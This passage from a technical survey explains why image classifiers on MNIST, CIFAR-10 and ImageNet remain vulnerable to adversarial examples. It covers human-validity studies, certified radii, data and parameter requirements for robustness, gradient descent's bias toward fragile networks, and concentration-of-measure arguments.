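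Networks trained to resist larger changes disagreed with people more often. They can still do well on the ordinary test set because MNIST digits are unusually uniform. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue to whether an MNIST digit is an 8, and changes of up to 0.4 don't destroy it. This clue would be much less useful for digits in general. Training on shifted and rotated digits brought the networks closer to human judgement, but those trained to resist large changes still did worse than an undefended network.

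For photographs, Tramèr and colleagues cite experiments in which ℓ∞ changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10, and others in which changes of 32/255 turned one class into another. Both sizes are close to the upper limit of 27/255 derived from the distances between training images. Even at 8/255, Bartoldson and colleagues judged that 727 of the 2,629 attack images their network misclassified were invalid.

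Three people and GPT-4, a language model that also accepts images, labelled these images. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four labels matched the original class, or if one person chose that class with high confidence. Of the invalid images, 39% were "deceptive", meaning that the network and most of the people assigned them the same wrong class. The others showed no clear object.

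People were about 90% accurate on the whole attacked test set, but on the 2,629 images alone, the average person was right about 64% of the time and GPT-4 44%. People's accuracy on these images was 25% lower than on the unaltered versions, so they must have misread more than a tenth of the originals. Some of their errors were therefore due to difficult photographs rather than the attack. The attack was also aimed at the network, so these results do not show how people would do against changes designed to fool them.

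No single radius can suit every change to an image. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, a change with an ℓ2 norm of 19. Random noise of the same norm left the goldfinch clearly recognisable. They proved that finding a distance that always agrees with human labels is as hard as solving the classification task, because with such a distance one could classify any picture correctly by copying the label of its nearest neighbour.

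The changes that altered human labels were much larger in ℓ2 norm than the usual certified radii. The MNIST row below comes from another of Tramèr and colleagues' attacks, which changed a median of 25 pixels when it succeeded. Each pixel can change by at most 1, so the median change has an ℓ2 norm of at most √25 = 5. The certified figures for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are the best LipNeXt results.

| Images | Change that made people see another class | ℓ2 length | Certified ℓ2 radius |
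|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 25 pixels redrawn | At most 5 | 1.02 for half the images |
| CIFAR-10 | Attack of 8/255 on every value | At most 1.74 | 0.14 for 82%, 0.42 for 56% |
| ImageNet | Goldfinch or hermit crab replaced with a fruit | 19 and 22 | 1 for 22% |

These lengths are upper limits, since smaller changes might also have worked. The CIFAR-10 row covers only about 280 of the 10,000 test images, and these had all already fooled a robust network, so most photographs probably allow larger changes. Even for these 280 images, the known change of class may be up to four times as far away as the largest radius papers usually report for CIFAR-10, and twelve times as far as the smallest.

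## Why training misses the wide-margin classifiers that exist

The classes in standard image datasets are separated widely enough that some classifier correctly labels every image and everything within a larger-than-usual radius of it. Training finds networks that come fairly close to this on the training images, but much of their robustness disappears on new photographs. Researchers have blamed too little data, networks that are too small, and gradient descent, which can arrive at a fragile solution even when a robust one exists.

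### Robust on the training images, fragile on new ones

Yang and colleagues trained networks with several methods and attacked the training and test images with ten steps of projected gradient descent. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. Dropout, a standard way to reduce overfitting, switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step.

| Training | Test accuracy, unaltered | Training images, attacked | Test images, attacked |
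|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 83.5% | 93.5% | 43.5% |
| Adversarial, with dropout | 85.2% | 87.1% | 43.1% |
| TRADES | 84.5% | 91.2% | 48.6% |
| TRADES, with dropout | 84.7% | 78.8% | 52.3% |

Adversarial training made the network robust on more than 90% of the training images but on fewer than half of the test images. The gap was much smaller on MNIST (2 to 3 percentage points) and Restricted ImageNet (8 points), although the radius for Restricted ImageNet was only about one grey level.

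Yang and colleagues also searched for the steepest change in each network's output near the test images. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training reduced this estimate of the local Lipschitz constant from 426 to 26, and TRADES reduced it to 13. In these networks, a smaller constant went with a larger gap between training and test accuracy, whereas in a linear classifier it goes with a wider margin and better results on new data.

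Dropout narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy under attack, but mostly by lowering training accuracy. For TRADES on CIFAR-10, the gap shrank by 16 points because training accuracy under attack fell by 12 points and test accuracy under attack rose by 4. The gain was larger on SVHN, where a TRADES network's test accuracy under attack rose from 54.4% to 62.4%. Dropout did not help plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10.

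A stronger attack would lower these figures, but weak attacks do not explain the gap between training and test accuracy, because it also appears in certified accuracy. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) trained a 1-Lipschitz network whose certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 was 93% on the CIFAR-10 training images but only 62% on the test images.

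### Why robustness can take more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues showed in 2018 that learning a robust classifier can take far more examples than learning an accurate one. They modelled the images of each class as a Gaussian distribution. According to Prach and Lampert's summary, one example is then enough to learn an accurate classifier, but the number needed for robustness to ℓ∞ changes of size ε grows at least as fast as ε²√d/log d, where d is the number of values in an image.

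A small calculation shows where the √d comes from. Suppose one class consists of a fixed pattern of 3,072 values, each +1 or −1, plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation 3.7. The other class has the same pattern with every sign reversed, plus similar noise. A linear classifier can use the values of a single labelled example as its weights. These weights are mostly noise, but over 3,072 values the noise largely cancels while the pattern adds up, so the classifier misclassifies only about one new image in 10,000.

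An attacker can match the direction of each change to the sign of its weight, so the noise in the weights no longer cancels. The typical ℓ∞ margin is 0.33, compared with 1 for a classifier that uses the true pattern. Averaging 14 examples reduces the noise in the weights to about 1 and raises the margin to 0.86. In Schmidt and colleagues' model, the noise can grow as the fourth root of d. The number of examples needed to average it out grows as the square of the noise, so it can grow as √d.

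Prach and Lampert proved a more extreme result, which they call "No Free Robustness". For any number of training examples n, they construct a family of two-class problems with three properties:

- Every problem in the family has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy.
- A simple learning method always finds a linear classifier with 100% ordinary accuracy.
- Whatever the learning method, its robust accuracy after n examples is below 51% on average over the family.

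In this construction, the first d−1 of an example's d values are each +1 or −1 at random. A fixed rule assigns a label to each of the 2^(d−1) possible combinations, and each problem in the family has a different rule. The last value has a tiny size δ and the same sign as the label. A classifier that reads only that sign is perfectly accurate, but a change of size δ can set the value to zero. A robust classifier has to use the rule. Such a classifier exists. It rounds each of the first d−1 values to +1 or −1 and looks up the label, which works for any change shorter than 1.

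The rules include every possible assignment of labels, so a learner cannot infer the labels of other combinations from those in the training set. For 50,000 examples, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, the construction uses d = 23, which gives about 4.2 million combinations. The training set covers at most 1.2% of them, and a robust learner can only guess on the rest, so its robust accuracy is at most 50.6%.

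A photograph's class, by contrast, is related to the classes of similar photographs, so the theorem does not show that robust classifiers are this hard to learn on CIFAR-10.

### Faint clues in real photographs

To see whether CIFAR-10 has anything in common with their construction, Prach and Lampert ranked the principal components of the training images, which are directions in pixel space, by how much the images vary along them. They then removed some of the components from every image and trained an ordinary network and a 1-Lipschitz network on what remained. The certified figures are for a radius of 36/255.

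| Components kept | Share of variance | Ordinary network, test accuracy | Certified, training images | Certified, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 64% | 31% |
| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 89% | 61% |
| 513–3,072 | 2% | 85% | 9% | 9% |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74% | 86% | 65% | 35% |
| All | 100% | 94% | 93% | 62% |

The components from 513 onwards carry only 2% of the variance, yet an ordinary network reached 85% accuracy using them alone. Like the tiny last value in the theorem, they predict the class well, but small changes can overwhelm them. The first 16 components are large enough for a robust network to use, but what it learns from them carries over poorly to new images. When Prach and Lampert kept both groups and removed components 17 to 512, ordinary accuracy was 86% and certified accuracy only 35%.

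CIFAR-10, though, is a much milder case than the one in the theorem. Components 17 to 512 are strong and informative enough to raise certified test accuracy from 31% to 61%, nearly as high as with complete images.

Longer training on the same images helped less and less, but each doubling of the training set added about 5 points to certified accuracy. Prach and Lampert suggest that a network does better on a test image when it has seen a similar training image. They measured how the distance to the nearest training image shrinks as the dataset grows, and found that CIFAR-10 behaves as if its images varied in only about 28 dimensions. Even in 28 dimensions, halving that distance takes about 270 million (2²⁸) times as many images.

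By one estimate, a training set would need at least 10³¹ images before the one nearest to a new image was typically within an ℓ2 distance of about 1. Copying the label of the nearest training image would then give a robust classifier. Neural networks aren't bound by this estimate, since they already certify most CIFAR-10 test images at a radius of 36/255 after training on 50,000 photographs. But it does suggest that collecting more photographs will bring slow progress unless networks also generalise better from each one.

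### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

A model with n adjustable numbers, or parameters, can usually fit n data points. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting them with a small Lipschitz constant takes many more. If a function with p parameters fits n noisy examples with d values each, its Lipschitz constant must be at least of the order of

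√(n·d / p).

Keeping the constant near 1 therefore takes about n·d parameters. The law has three assumptions:

- The labels contain random noise, and the function's squared error on the training data is below the noise level, so it must have memorised some of the noise.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any function with a small Lipschitz constant is nearly constant on most of them. If the constant is L, the probability that the function differs from its average by t or more is at most 2·exp(−d·t²/(2c·L²)) for a fixed number c. Gaussian inputs, points spread evenly over a sphere, and mixtures of such distributions all qualify.
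- The function varies smoothly with its parameters, and the parameters are not extremely large.

The proof is simplest for labels that are +1 or −1 at random. A function with Lipschitz constant L stays close to its average on most inputs, so either the set where it equals +1 or the set where it equals −1 has probability at most about exp(−d/L²). Since both labels are common in the data, the chance that one fixed function fits all n examples is at most about exp(−n·d/L²). Ignoring logarithms, a model with p parameters can represent about exp(p) noticeably different functions. For any of them to have a reasonable chance of fitting, p must be at least about n·d/L², and solving for L gives the law.

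The table gives √(n·d/p) for CIFAR-10, where n is 50,000, with d as either the full 3,072 dimensions or the 28 that Prach and Lampert estimated. The law uses a scale on which a typical input has length 1, so two unrelated images are about 1.4 apart. Labelling them +1 and −1 already requires a slope of about 1.4, so table values below that add no real constraint.

| Parameters | d = 3,072 | d = 28 |
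|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 55 | 5.3 |
| 1 million | 12 | 1.2 |
| 64 million | 1.5 | 0.15 |
| 256 million | 0.8 | 0.07 |

A network needs about 64 million parameters if the rule uses the full dimension, but a million is enough if it uses 28 dimensions. The two LipNeXt networks that Hu and colleagues compared on CIFAR-10 have 64 and 256 million parameters, so by this rule their size should not be what limits them.

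These figures show how the bound scales but omit its constants. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) gives explicit constants. Even with their most favourable values and Gaussian inputs, its bound guarantees only that a model with 50,000 parameters and 3,072 dimensions has a Lipschitz constant of at least about 0.055, compared with 55 in the table. The law therefore places no useful proven limit on CIFAR-10 networks.

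Later work has relaxed the assumptions. Peter obtains the same scaling for inputs that satisfy a weaker condition than isoperimetry, provided the model is not too large for its data (at most about 790,000 parameters for CIFAR-10). *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the condition altogether. According to Peter, one of its bounds grows as n^(1/d) however many parameters the model has, but n^(1/d) is only 1.004 for CIFAR-10's full dimension. He also reports that in July 2026 Shmalo proved a version for two-layer networks with weights of any size.

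Bubeck and Sellke speculated that robust ImageNet classifiers might not exist yet because networks were too small. They assumed an effective dimension about a hundred times smaller than the number of pixel values and estimated that a robust classifier would need 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters. LipNeXt has two billion, which would be at least five times too few. But Bubeck and Sellke also cite an estimate that ImageNet has about 40 dimensions, which would lower the requirement to some 560 million, fewer than LipNeXt has. Nobody knows the right dimension, so the law doesn't show whether today's ImageNet networks are large enough.

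### Whether the networks underfit

Huster and colleagues had seen signs of underfitting in their penalised MNIST networks. Prach and Lampert tested whether modern 1-Lipschitz networks also underfit by training two of them to overfit CIFAR-10. They set a larger margin in the loss, turned off random cropping and flipping, and trained for 3,000 passes through the data. The simpler network, which had no convolutions, certified almost every training image even at a radius of 1, but its test results were far worse.

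On CIFAR-10, these networks are large enough to fit the available images robustly. Prach and Lampert add that fitting a much larger training set would probably require larger networks. Network size may be a limit on ImageNet, where LipNeXt's certified accuracy was still rising as the model grew.

The 1-Lipschitz design itself doesn't prevent good results on new images either. With one setting of the loss, Prach and Lampert's network classified 93.2% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images correctly but certified none at 36/255. With another setting, the same design had 76.8% ordinary accuracy and 61.7% certified accuracy. It could do either task fairly well, but not both with any one setting they tried.

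A large network isn't necessarily robust. Bubeck and Sellke's law gives a minimum number of parameters. Their matching construction reaches a small Lipschitz constant with n·(d + 1) parameters by storing every training example with a smooth bump around it. Peter cites a study by Bombari and colleagues in which a simple type of model with random hidden features stayed fragile however large it was. Which of the many possible solutions a network reaches depends on training.

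### The margin that gradient descent widens

Training with cross-entropy keeps enlarging a network's weights even after it classifies every training image correctly. In a two-layer ReLU network, doubling every weight multiplies the score by four without changing any prediction. Only the relative sizes of the weights matter, and theorems by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky describe where they settle. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and −1, they approach a stationary point of this problem:

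minimise ‖θ‖², with y·f(x) at least 1 for every training image x,

where θ is the list of all weights and f is the score. A stationary point meets the first-order conditions for a minimum but need not be one. The theorems describe gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

For a linear classifier, this is the support vector machine, so the solution has the widest possible input margin. With a hidden layer, the solution still has the largest scores relative to the length of θ, but these scores no longer measure distance in pixel space. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) gives an example in which maximising one conflicts with maximising the other.

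The example has d training images. Image i has the value √d in position i and zeros elsewhere, and half of the images belong to each class. Both networks below have one hidden unit per image, which adds to or subtracts from the score according to that image's class:

- In the robust network, unit i computes ReLU(2x_i/√d − 1). At each training image exactly one unit is active, and the others switch on only after a change of length √d/2. No shorter change can flip the prediction.
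- In the fragile network, unit i computes ReLU(x_i/√d). Every unit that is inactive at a training image is exactly at its threshold, so a small step can switch on all the units of the opposite class at once.

Both networks give every training image a score of +1 or −1. For d = 3,072, flipping the robust network's prediction takes a change of length 27.7, while flipping the fragile network's takes just over 1.4. Yet the fragile network does much better on the measure that gradient descent improves. If we rescale the two layers to minimise ‖θ‖ without changing the scores, ‖θ‖² is about 55 times larger for the robust network. The robust network needs the −1 in each unit to keep the other units off, and that constant makes ‖θ‖ much larger.

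### Provably fragile solutions

Vardi and colleagues proved that this happens for every stationary point. Their theorem covers m training images of length √d that are nearly perpendicular to one another, with a sizeable fraction in each class. If the images are exactly perpendicular, m can be at most about d/3. For these images, there is a two-layer network that can be fooled only by changes of length on the order of √d, the largest possible. But if gradient flow fits the training images, it converges to a network that can be fooled by a change of length on the order of √(d/m).

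The attack moves an image slightly towards every training image of the opposite class and away from every training image of its own. With m nearly perpendicular training images, the total effect on the score grows in proportion to m, while the length of the change grows only like √m. The same change, reversed for images of the other class, works on every training image and on every network that gradient flow could reach, whatever its width or starting weights. This may also explain why attacks transfer between networks, which the early Lipschitz account did not explain.

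In experiments with random images and labels, Vardi and colleagues found the same weakness with up to d^1.5 training images, well above the number the theorem allows. Networks with 100 to 8,000 hidden units were about equally fragile.

The theorem covers only attacks on the training images, and only when there are fewer images than dimensions. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) removes both limits by assuming that the data form k clusters with nearly perpendicular centres. It proves that the trained network is accurate on new examples, but that a single change of the order of √(d/k) flips the predicted labels of nearly all of them. Another two-layer network exists for the same data that withstands changes of √d/8. Training on more examples from the same clusters does not help, although giving each new image the label of its nearest training image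 would be robust if the clusters were tight.

However, the theorem's conditions allow at most nine clusters of radius about 1 in 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 image. For k = 9, √(d/k) is only three times smaller than √d, so the result is more striking for very large d than at this size. *Feature Averaging* (2024) reports the same factor of √k for gradient descent in a similar setting.

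### Changing the bias

Whether training finds the fragile solution also depends on the activation function. *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (Min and Vidal, 2024) studies two classes made up of K clusters, whose centres are perpendicular and have length 1. It argues that ReLU units tend to line up with the average of all the clusters in a class. The resulting network is accurate, but a change of about 1/√K fools it. If each unit lines up with a single cluster instead, the network can withstand a change of almost √2/2, which is the best possible because it is half the distance between two centres. For ten clusters, the two radii are 0.32 and 0.71.

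Min and Vidal therefore proposed an activation that multiplies each unit's ReLU output by a power of the cosine of the angle between the input and the unit's weights. A unit that points at the average of six clusters has a cosine of 0.41 with each of them. Multiplying by the squared cosine reduces its response to any one cluster to a sixth of its ReLU output, so training pushes units towards individual clusters instead.

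They proved the two radii for idealised networks, but it is partly a conjecture that training reaches those networks. Their proof about training covers only the early phase, on a simplified dataset, and simulations with ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions agreed with it. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026) cites a later paper on the same kind of data (Gaussian clusters with perpendicular centres), *Gradient flow provably learns robust classifiers for orthonormal GMMs*.

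Min and Vidal also trained two-layer networks to tell even from odd MNIST digits, and to classify photographs from a pretrained network's features. In both tests, the new activation made the networks more accurate and more robust under attack than ReLU did. But the MNIST units did not learn individual digits, so the theory does not fully explain the improvement.

All of these proofs concern two-layer networks trained on unaltered images. They help explain why ordinary training produces margins as small as the median of 0.08 that Ding and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10. They apply less directly to defended networks, because adversarial training uses altered images and a 1-Lipschitz network cannot raise its scores by enlarging its weights. Both methods produce networks that are robust on more than 90% of the CIFAR-10 training images at the usual radii, so their main weakness on that dataset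 is with new photographs.

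## Does high dimension alone put an error close to every image?

If high dimension alone made margins small, better training could not widen them much. Several theorems suggest that it does. They use concentration of measure to show that, under certain assumptions about how images are distributed, even a small set of errors lies close to almost every image, whatever the classifier.

If a red cap around the north pole of a sphere of radius 1 covers 1% of the surface, then in three dimensions the cap's edge is 0.98 above the plane of the equator, and most of the surface is far from it. In 3,072 dimensions, the edge is only 0.042 above that plane. The squares of a point's 3,072 coordinates add up to 1, so each coordinate, including the height, is typically about 1/√3,072, or 0.018. Nearly the whole surface is therefore close to the equator, and a typical point has to move only about 0.04 to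 reach the cap. No other region covering 1% of the surface is further from the remaining points on average.

The Gaussian distribution behaves in the same way, with a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary) in place of the cap. According to the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if a set has probability Φ(a), the share of points within a distance r of it is at least

Φ(a + r/σ).

Here σ is the standard deviation of each coordinate, and Φ is the same function as in randomized smoothing. For a set with probability 1%, a is −2.33, so at least half of all points lie within 2.33σ of the set and at least 99% lie within 4.65σ. By comparison, a typical point in 3,072 dimensions is 55σ from the centre.

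### Noise and a flat boundary

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used this geometry to relate errors under random noise to adversarial examples. If the decision boundary near a picture is flat and a share μ of the picture's noisy copies lands beyond it, the formula from randomized smoothing gives the boundary's distance from the unaltered picture:

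distance = −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ).

If noise with σ = 0.1 causes errors 1% of the time, the boundary is 0.23 away. On CIFAR-10, this noise has a typical length of 0.1 × 55.4, or 5.54, 24 times the distance to the boundary. In three dimensions, its typical length would be only 0.17, less than that distance.

Noise of length 5.54 typically moves the picture just 0.1 perpendicular to the boundary, and the rest of the movement is parallel to it. An attacker can put the whole change into the perpendicular direction, so a length of 0.23 is enough. In d dimensions, a random change typically has to be √d times as long as a directed one to move the picture equally far towards the boundary. That is a factor of 55 on CIFAR-10 and 388 on ImageNet. (The factor in the example is 24 because only 1% of the noisy copies had to cross, and those copies move at least 2.33 times as far as is typical.)

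For certain families of classifiers, if robustness to random noise stays fixed as the dimension d grows, the adversarial change needed to cause an error shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard described this relationship in 2016, and *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) summarises the early proofs. The relationship explains why Szegedy and colleagues' MNIST networks made no errors under random noise that was larger than the adversarial changes. It also fits Brau and colleagues' remark that adversarial changes take little computation to find but rarely occur by chance.

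Real decision boundaries are not flat, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on five CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test picture, they found the noise level σ at which 1% of noisy copies were misclassified, then used projected gradient descent to look for the nearest error. For most pictures, the distance to the error they found was close to the flat-boundary prediction. Adversarial training and training on noisy pictures both moved errors further away and made the networks more accurate in noise. An adversarially trained MNIST network was an exception, as it resisted small attacks better but was no more accurate in noise.

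The formula can be far off for a single image. For one photograph of a panda, the model classified 0.1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.08 as a miniature poodle, so the formula predicts a boundary with that class at a distance of 0.246. A targeted attack found one at 0.189. But an attack that could aim for any class found an image classified as an indri, a kind of lemur, at 0.024.

The formula also gives no guarantee for unaltered pictures, because the boundary around them may be curved. Suppose a classifier errs on exactly the pictures more than 5.71 away from the original. At σ = 0.1, about 1% of noisy copies are that far away, yet the original's margin is 5.71, about 25 times the distance the formula gives for a flat boundary. The isoperimetric inequality holds for a boundary of any shape, but it applies to the noisy copies. If 1% of the copies are errors, at least half of all copies lie within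 0.23 of an error, but the original, at their centre, may be much further from one.

For typical networks, then, adversarial examples are about as close to an image as the networks' error rates in noise would suggest. This doesn't explain why the networks make those errors. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on images with noise of σ = 0.15. It classified 99.9% of the noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of the noisy test images. Adversarially trained networks have a similar gap between training and test accuracy under attack.

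### Theorems about idealised images

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, replaced photographs with points on two concentric spheres, one for each class, with radii of 1 and 1.3. They proved that if a classifier misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere in n dimensions, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most of the order of

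Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n.

For a 1% error rate in 500 dimensions, this distance is about 0.10. To double it, the error rate would have to fall to about 1.6 in a million.

The trained networks came close to this limit. One made no errors on 20 million random points, yet an attack found errors on the inner sphere at an average distance of 0.18. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

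But the theorem restricts only classifiers that make errors. A classifier that checks whether a point is more than 1.15 from the centre makes no errors, and moving a point on the spheres by less than 0.15 never changes its answer. With unlimited training data, a network with quadratic units learned a perfect boundary. With a million examples, it was still wrong along more than 300 of the 500 axes, although its errors were too rare to find by random sampling. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method for building a nearly perfect robust classifier for the spheres from a modest amount of data.

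Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody extended the result from spheres to any concentrated space. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) restates the theorem. Of all possible sets of errors at a given error rate, one has the fewest images within the attack radius, and that count is the minimum number of errors under attack for any classifier with that error rate. In standard concentrated spaces, even a 1% error rate is enough to put an error near almost every input, at a distance that becomes negligible relative to the input's length as the dimension grows.

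*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) proves that most pictures in the cube of all possible pictures, where every pixel value is between 0 and 1, have a nearby adversarial example in ℓ2, provided that no class is too concentrated in a small part of the cube. A simple version follows from the Gaussian inequality. Applying Φ to each coordinate of a Gaussian point with σ = 1 produces a uniformly random point in the cube and shrinks distances by a factor of at least √(2π), about 2.5. So if a classifier gives one label to half of the cube, at least 99.4% of the cube lies within an ℓ2 distance of 1 of that half. For comparison, the cube's diagonal is 55.4 for CIFAR-10.

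The guarantee depends heavily on the assumption about density. If the pictures in a class use only half of the range of each pixel value, the class fills at most 1/2^3,072 of the cube. By the same calculation, covering 99% of the class then requires a distance of about 26. Two random points in the cube are typically only 22.6 apart, so the guarantee is useless. Real photographs are far more restricted still, because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar.

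In ℓ∞, the guarantee of a nearby error gives no useful bound in high dimensions, even for evenly spread classes. For example, a classifier that only checks whether one particular pixel value is above 0.5 has an average ℓ∞ margin of 0.25 over the cube, however many other pixels there are.

Fawzi and colleagues assumed that a generator turns d independent Gaussian numbers into a picture. If changing these numbers by a distance t moves the picture by at most L·t, and no class contains more than half of the pictures, then more than 80% of pictures lie within 2L of one with a different label. This holds for any classifier, even a perfect one. If a typical picture has length about √d, then 2L is relatively small when d is large and L is not. The same argument shows that two accurate classifiers share many adversarial examples, which may help explain why examples that fool one classifier often fool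 another.

The theorem would also apply to people, so Fawzi and colleagues point out that if small changes cannot fool people, no generator that is both smooth and very high-dimensional can describe natural images.

To calculate distances, they trained generators with d = 100. For CIFAR-10, their bound implies that at least a quarter of pictures can get a different label after a change of 10% of a typical picture's length. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 with a root-mean-square of one half, that length is 27.7, so the change is about 2.8. The corresponding change was 0.02% of a picture's length for an ordinary network and 0.2% for an adversarially trained one. The bound therefore allows margins 50 times as wide as those of the adversarially trained network. For SVHN, the bound allows 36% of a picture's length, and the most robust network reached 1.4%. These bounds depend on how well the generator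 imitates real pictures and on an estimate of its smoothness.

*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) uses a similar inequality for rotations to prove that convolutional networks with random weights have adversarial examples, but the proof does not cover trained networks.

### Measuring concentration in real images

Researchers can test whether natural images are concentrated by looking for a counterexample, a region that contains a few per cent of all images and has few other images nearby. A classifier that erred only on images in that region would have an ordinary error rate and hardly any adversarial examples.

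Gilmer and colleagues found a half-space, along the direction in which MNIST digits vary most, that contains 1% of the digits. A classifier that was wrong only in this half-space would have a 1% error rate, and the average ℓ2 distance from a digit to the nearest error would be 6.59. For an ordinary convolutional network with a similar error rate, 0.7%, the average distance was 1.3.

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues looked for error regions that ℓ∞ attacks could reach from only a few images. They enclosed dense clusters of images in boxes, treated everything outside the boxes as errors, and counted how many held-out images lay within the attack radius of the error region. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, used half-spaces as error regions instead. They searched for directions along which images vary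 a lot compared with how far an attacker can move them. Overall brightness is plausibly one such direction. If a classifier erred only on the very brightest pictures, an attacker would have to brighten most pictures a lot to cause an error.

The table shows the share of test images in the error region, followed by the share in or near it.

| Images and ℓ∞ radius | Boxes (2019) | Half-spaces (2021) |
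|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1.15% → 7.24% | 1.25% → 1.75% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 5.72% → 8.13% | 5.14% → 5.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 5.94% → 18.13% | 5.22% → 6.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 5.28% → 28.83% | 5.19% → 7.34% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | 8.83% → 10.17% | 5.23% → 5.56% |

Each result is an example of a region that grows slowly, so a better search can only lower the second figure, as happened between 2019 and 2021. Prescott and colleagues also tested both methods on Gaussian data in 784 dimensions, where the smallest possible figure is known to be 25.95%. The half-space method gave 26.37% and the box method gave 89.75%.

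On CIFAR-10, the 2019 estimates already left a large gap between the expanded region and a trained network's error under attack. A region containing 14.2% of images grew to 29.2% when expanded by 8/255, whereas an adversarially trained network by Madry and colleagues, with a 12.7% error rate, misclassified 52.96% of images under attack. On MNIST, the expanded region contained 8.28% of images and the network's error under attack was 10.70%, which made the network look nearly optimal. It no longer looked that way after Prescott and colleagues lowered the 8.28% estimate to 1.75%.

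### Errors that a trained network would make

A trained network is unlikely to err only on the brightest pictures. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, object that concentration estimates ignore labels. For two overlapping Gaussian classes, they proved that the region with the fewest neighbours is a half-space. When the error rate is small, this half-space lies far from the boundary between the classes, so any sensible method would classify the points in it correctly.

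They therefore searched only among regions where people are unsure of the label. They scored each CIFAR-10 test image by adding the share of annotators who rejected the official label to the largest share who agreed on another one. The score averaged below 0.1 over all test images, but between 0.17 and 0.23 over the images that leading robust networks misclassified. For error regions with an average score of at least 0.17 and an 8% error rate, they estimated a maximum robust accuracy of about 82% at 8/255. Without the minimum score, the estimate was 90%. The best network at the time had 66% accuracy under attack.

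The top model on RobustBench has since reached 73.71% robust accuracy, about 8 points below the lower estimate of 82%. That estimate is not a proven ceiling, because Zhang and Evans found their regions by a greedy search. A better search might find a region with fewer neighbours, as happened with the unrestricted estimates. In addition, the drop from 90% to 82% comes from ambiguous pictures, not high dimension.

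### How much of the small radius concentration explains

Prescott and colleagues' CIFAR-10 region grows by only 1.1 percentage points when expanded to include every image within 8/255 of it. Concentration therefore cannot force a network with an error rate of about 5% to lose more than about 1.1 points of accuracy under attack. The leading RobustBench model, with an error rate of 6.3%, loses 20 points.

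The relevant distance for certified radii is ℓ2. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues found a region containing 5.14% of CIFAR-10 images that grew to 5.83% when expanded by an ℓ2 radius of 0.49. The best LipNeXt network loses 37 percentage points of accuracy between unaltered images and a certified radius of 0.42, and concentration accounts for at most about one of those points.

These estimates cover only small images, so they do not settle the question for ImageNet. They also rely on finite samples, but the half-space figures changed little once the search had several thousand training images. Prescott and colleagues concluded that concentration is not the main cause of adversarial examples on these datasets. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, similarly says that the sphere theorem alone probably does not explain practical adversarial examples.

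High dimension could still matter through the regions that a network assigns to each class. Salvatore and colleagues modelled such a region as a randomly placed ellipsoid and calculated its distance from a random point in the CIFAR-10 cube. If the ellipsoid has only a few dimensions, the distance is about 22, roughly the same as between two random points. If it extends in all 3,072 dimensions, the distance falls to about 7. However, an attack on Ding and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network found errors at a median distance of 0.08, almost 90 times closer than the full-dimensional ellipsoid. The dimension of the regions in this simple model therefore cannot account for how close the errors are, and the regions' shape and position near real photographs must also matter.

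## Boundaries that run close to the data in directions images do not vary

A certified ball extends equally far in every direction of pixel space, but photographs vary in only a few of those directions. Prach and Lampert found that CIFAR-10 behaves as if its images varied in about 28 dimensions, although each image has 3,072 values. A random change to an image has, on average, less than 1% of its squared length along any 28 directions chosen in advance. Almost every image in the ball is therefore a photograph plus a pattern that photographs don't contain, and the certificate has to cover all of these images.

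Training gives a network little guidance about how to respond to changes in directions the training images do not vary. In MNIST, for example, the corner pixels are always black, with a value of zero. In a fully connected network, the gradient of a first-layer weight is proportional to the value of its pixel, so the weights on the corner pixels keep their random starting values unless weight decay shrinks them. These weights have no effect on test digits, whose corners are also black, but they can affect the output if an attacker brightens the corners.

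Realistic pictures form a small, low-dimensional set that researchers call the natural image manifold. According to several accounts of adversarial examples, networks classify images in this set well but classify nearby images outside it badly.

### Tilting a boundary without losing accuracy

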